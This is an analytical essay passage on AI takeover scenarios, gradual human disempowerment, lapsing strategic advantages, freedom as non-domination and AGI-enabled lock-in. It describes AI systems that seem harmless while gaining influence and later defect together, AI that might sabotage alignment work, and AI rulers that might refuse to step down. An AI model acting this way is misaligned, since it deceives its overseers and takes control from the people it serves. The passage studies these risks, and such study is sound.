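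In Christiano's second scenario, humanity goes out "with a bang". Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, because such systems have a good reason to perform well while people are deciding how much to trust them. They would be useful and look harmless for as long as that was the best way to gain influence. The danger comes when society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might cause the first failures, which would cause others. The influence-seeking systems would then gain more by competing for what was left than by continuing to cooperate. Humans might also lose control without a visible disaster, for example if military leaders gave an order and the army ignored it.

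It is unclear whether anyone has a DSA in the second scenario. AI systems that control armies of machines lack one as a group only because they have no common plan, but a shock that gave them all a reason to stop obeying at once could have much the same effect as a plan.

### Whether everyone would lose control

The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that these trends would concentrate power in a few hands but probably not take it from everyone. Even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own the machines and receive the income from them. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to subsistence level, and governments could tax whatever remained. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would want truthful AI advisers, which would warn them if they were losing control. These leaders would also be few enough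 to agree on a remedy. The essay guesses that a future in which developers solve alignment and all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

In his essay, Christiano replies to the point about ownership by distinguishing wealth on paper from effective control over resources. He imagines investors who own more and more but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking that they are affecting the world. This reply works only if the investors can't get truthful advice, so the disagreement is largely about how well developers will have aligned AI by then.

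Gradual disempowerment is most distinct from other dangers if alignment is mediocre, so that AI systems don't try to seize power but don't fully serve people's interests either. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that alignment probably wouldn't stay mediocre, because millions of AI systems would be working on it for years at more than 100 times human speed. They would probably solve the problem unless they were deliberately sabotaging the work, in which case they would be seeking power.

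The essay also makes the strongest case it can for the opposite view. In its scenario, about twenty leading AI companies are spread over several rival blocs, and many users prefer an AI that flatters them to one that tells them the truth. People who hand over more decisions to AI get ahead of more cautious people, and adopt beliefs that justify handing them over, such as that an AI's own projects are as worthwhile as anyone else's.

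An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen without anyone becoming poorer. People direct 90 per cent of the world's capital and let AI systems use the other 10 per cent as they like. The capital that people direct grows by 5 per cent a year, and the rest grows by 10 per cent. People's share falls to about 47 per cent after fifty years and 8 per cent after a hundred, although by then they direct more than 130 times as much capital as at the start. A tax that took half of the AI systems' yearly returns and gave the money to people would stop the decline. The outcome therefore depends on whether governments would still be willing and able to collect the tax, and the comparison with oil states casts doubt on that.

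The essay also objects that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help them. This is a good reason to put off some of the work, but it assumes that people would notice the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control might decline so subtly that people would give up their authority before anyone noticed. It suggests tracking the decline over time, as long-term studies do, but says researchers first need a clear definition of what to measure. People would also have to be able to respond without losing too much, and Christiano expects that a state that slowed down would quickly fall behind others economically and militarily.

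The decline might begin while people still appear to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that workers will probably compete with people using AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous systems. If the assistants distort their users' beliefs or values, but those users still outperform people working alone, a growing share of important work could stop reflecting what people want, even though a human approves all of it.

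Jedlička objects instead that these scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Kulveit and colleagues include many feedback loops, but only ones that make the decline worse. In reality, people act on what they expect to happen. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Fear of AI could similarly start political movements and serious conflicts before AI was capable of what people feared. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a *social singularity* and thinks it could divert or reverse the trends that gradual scenarios extrapolate.

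That is a strong reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to think people could recover from it. Strikers, like soldiers who refuse to join a coup, have power only while somebody needs them, so opposition will be most effective before AI does most of the work. Jedlička's argument is most reassuring if people react early, to what they expect AI to do.

A dominant power could in principle prevent gradual disempowerment, because companies and states hand over decisions to AI largely out of fear that others will do so first. Bostrom calls a world order with one decision-making agency at the top a singleton, and lists as one of its advantages that it could stop evolutionary pressures from leading to a terrible future. But everyone would then have to rely on whoever ran the singleton.

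### An advantage that nobody uses

An unused DSA lapses when others can defend themselves, which may happen long before they catch up with the holder. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly when it tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, though the United States still had far more bombs.

Suppose a leader gains a DSA in January because its AI can find and disable every other state's nuclear weapons. In March, its researchers discover how to protect an arsenal from such an attack. A rival that is six months behind makes the same discovery in September and takes three months to implement it. The DSA therefore lasts eleven months, even though the rival is still six months behind when it ends. It would last longer if the leader found a way round the new defence in the meantime. For those eleven months, the rival's survival depended on the leader's restraint, but by December the rival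 had regained everything it lost.

An actor whose decisive strategic advantage is about to lapse has a reason to attack now, even if it would prefer to wait. Suppose the actor values ruling the world at 100 and a failed attempt at 0, and has a 90 per cent chance of success. An immediate attempt is then worth 90. The actor thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its rivals are friendly, which would make peace worth 95, and a 30 per cent chance that they are hostile, which would make peace worth 20. It will find out which next year.

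If the DSA will last, the holder can wait, stay at peace with friendly rivals and attack hostile ones. Waiting is then worth

(0.7 × 95) + (0.3 × 90) = 93.5

which is better than attacking now. If the DSA will lapse before the holder learns anything, waiting means accepting peace in either case, and is worth only

(0.7 × 95) + (0.3 × 20) = 72.5

so it should attack now. It has the same values, the same chance of winning and the same opinion of its rivals as before. It attacks only because it would not be able to change its mind later.

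The rivals want to end the DSA as soon as possible, but if the holder sees that they will be safe in a year, it has a reason to act this year. They could try to prepare their defences secretly, or reassure the holder. If they could convince it that the chance of their being hostile was 5 per cent instead of 30, accepting peace would be worth 91.25 to the holder, and it would do better to let its DSA lapse. The weaker side's promises therefore matter here too, though most discussions of reassurance are about what the stronger side can promise.

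A holder could also use its advantage to keep that advantage from lapsing. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examine a scenario in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide. The government would have to stay ahead of other countries and turn its lead in AI into a decisive advantage over them, without causing a war, losing control of its AI or letting somebody seize power at home. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI and favour an international halt to dangerous AI development, rate the risk of harmful lock-in as high in this scenario and as medium even under a halt.

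If the project permanently prevented every other country from defending itself, those countries would have passed a point of no return, even if their governments stayed in place. They could keep their laws, taxes and elections only as long as the United States allowed it.

### The kindly master

While a DSA lasts, everyone else's future depends on what its holder decides. The philosopher Philip Pettit's work gives a reason to think they have already lost something, even if the holder never acts. A slave whose kind master never gives him an order can do whatever he likes, but only because his master lets him. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree because the master *dominates* him. One agent dominates another if it has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. Philosophers call this view of freedom republican.

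On this view, an unused DSA makes people everywhere unfree from the day its holder gets it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Pettit's argument to a superintelligent system that people have put in charge of part of government. Even if the system were perfectly benevolent, it would dominate people unless they could effectively contest its decisions. To contest a decision, they would have to be able to tell that it was arbitrary, and they might not understand the system's reasoning well enough to do so. Rost thinks that better institutions could solve some of the problems with such a government, for example by limiting its powers, but that solving this one would take new political theory.

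If the holder were a human government, people abroad might fully understand its decisions. They would still be dominated, because they could not vote in its elections, sue it successfully or resist it by force, though its own citizens might be able to do all three.

The opposing view is that power harms people only if somebody uses it. It builds on what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, the absence of obstacles to what a person might do. *Digital Domination* (2025), which defends the republican view, cites Ian Carter for the case against it. Carter argues that a negative account of liberty can already explain most of what is wrong with the slave's position. The slave may be able to speak his mind, but perhaps only if he also flatters his master. He is not free to speak his mind and be rude, because his master would probably stop him. If the master would not interfere whatever the slave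 did, the slave would be as free as anyone else.

Someone who agrees with Carter can still object strongly to an unused DSA, because the holder might use it later. If the holder has a 2 per cent chance of attacking each year, the chance of an attack within thirty years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. If the DSA lapses after two years, the chance is only about 4 per cent. So on Carter's view, the loss depends mostly on how long the advantage lasts and who has it. On Pettit's view, other people lose their freedom as soon as the holder gains the DSA, but regain it when they can defend themselves.

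The two views differ most about a permanent holder that would certainly never abuse its power. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that people would hardly notice in their daily lives, because it would only enforce background conditions such as security. Carter could say these people would be at least as free as people are today, and perhaps freer, because the machine would prevent wars, while Pettit would have to say none of them would ever be free.

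This may make Pettit's standard seem too demanding, since anyone's neighbours could overpower them by acting together, and everybody would then always be dominated. A defender of Pettit can reply that a crowd with no common plan is not an agent. The police and the courts could also punish the neighbours, but nobody could punish the holder of a DSA.

Even if Carter is right about what freedom is, a kind government may not stay kind, and people would have to be right about a permanent machine's character the first time. So they have good reason to want a DSA to end, or to gain some control over its holder, while the holder is still kind.

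### Whether a takeover would last

A takeover is irreversible only if the new regime lasts, and conquerors' regimes often have not. Alexander the Great's generals fought over his empire after he died in 323 BC and divided it among themselves. The Qin dynasty, which unified China in 221 BC, fell about fifteen years later. Some empires have survived for centuries, but eventually their rulers have quarrelled over the succession, their subjects have rebelled or stronger neighbours have attacked them.

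Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022, that a regime run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could avoid all of these. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an AGI-based institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the paper argues, it could pursue its founders' aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This would be an extreme case of *lock-in*, a state of affairs that is very unlikely to end for a very long time. AI systems do not age, so there need be no struggle over succession. They can copy themselves exactly, so the regime could fill its army and civil service with officials who share its aims. The paper claims only that such a regime is technically feasible, not that anyone will build one.

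The first premise is that the founders' aims could survive unchanged. Suppose a digital copy of them has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted each year. A single copy has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Now suppose the regime keeps nine copies and each year replaces any that differ from the majority. It loses the aims only if at least five copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of this in any year is about one in 80 million, so the aims have about a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

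This assumes that the copies go wrong independently, which is plausible for random damage but not for a flaw they all share. If such a flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of ruining every copy at once, the aims have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, however many copies there are.

The regime's AI systems must also aim to do what the founders intended. If nobody can align a powerful AI, the founders can't lock in their aims, though the AI might lock in its own instead.

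Even an aligned system would have to interpret the founders' aims in circumstances they never imagined. A rule to protect the family might be hard to apply to people who could make copies of themselves. The regime could keep a copy of a founder's mind, if that were possible, and ask it what the rule meant. But the copy might change its views as it learned more, and the regime would have to decide whether to treat this as wisdom or corruption. Restarting the copy from the same state before every question would stop its values from drifting, but would also stop it from learning from its mistakes, which might eventually make the regime less competent.

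**Removing every challenger.** The regime would also need to prevent rebellion and have no rivals outside its control. Surveillance, which Bostrom expected to help a singleton last, would help with this, but he also thought that wider use of cryptography might make some kinds of singleton harder to establish. Space settlements could be another problem, because one several light years away could prepare a revolt for years before the regime's capital received any sign of it. The regime could send loyal AI systems with every group of settlers, but it would have to do so from the beginning and never make a serious mistake.

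The fall of past empires is weak evidence that an AI regime would also fall, because none of them ruled the whole world or could do without human officials and soldiers. But removing the most familiar causes of collapse may not make a regime permanent. Suppose that each year an empire has a 0.2 per cent chance of falling to outside enemies, a 0.2 per cent chance of breaking up over the succession, and a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing for some other reason. It will last about 200 years on average. An AI regime with no enemies and no succession would still face the 0.1 per cent risk, and would last about 1,000 years on average. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to reduce its total risk to about 0.00007 per cent a year. Nobody has enough experience of such regimes to know whether that is possible.

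Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore make a good case that AI could help a regime last much longer than any empire has, but the figure of millions of years depends on eliminating causes of failure that people may not have thought of yet. The difference would hardly matter to the regime's first subjects, since even 1,000 years would span about forty generations.

A holder might also choose not to lock anything in. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, so that people could still compare them and learn from those that did well. The founders could also require a vote every fifty years on whether to keep the singleton. But the vote would protect people only if the AI systems running the singleton stepped down after losing.

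Loss of control can be irreversible even if no regime lasts. In the gradual scenario, AI companies and alliances might rise and fall for thousands of years, each with different aims. People would still not regain control if every new power could do without them as easily as the one it replaced.
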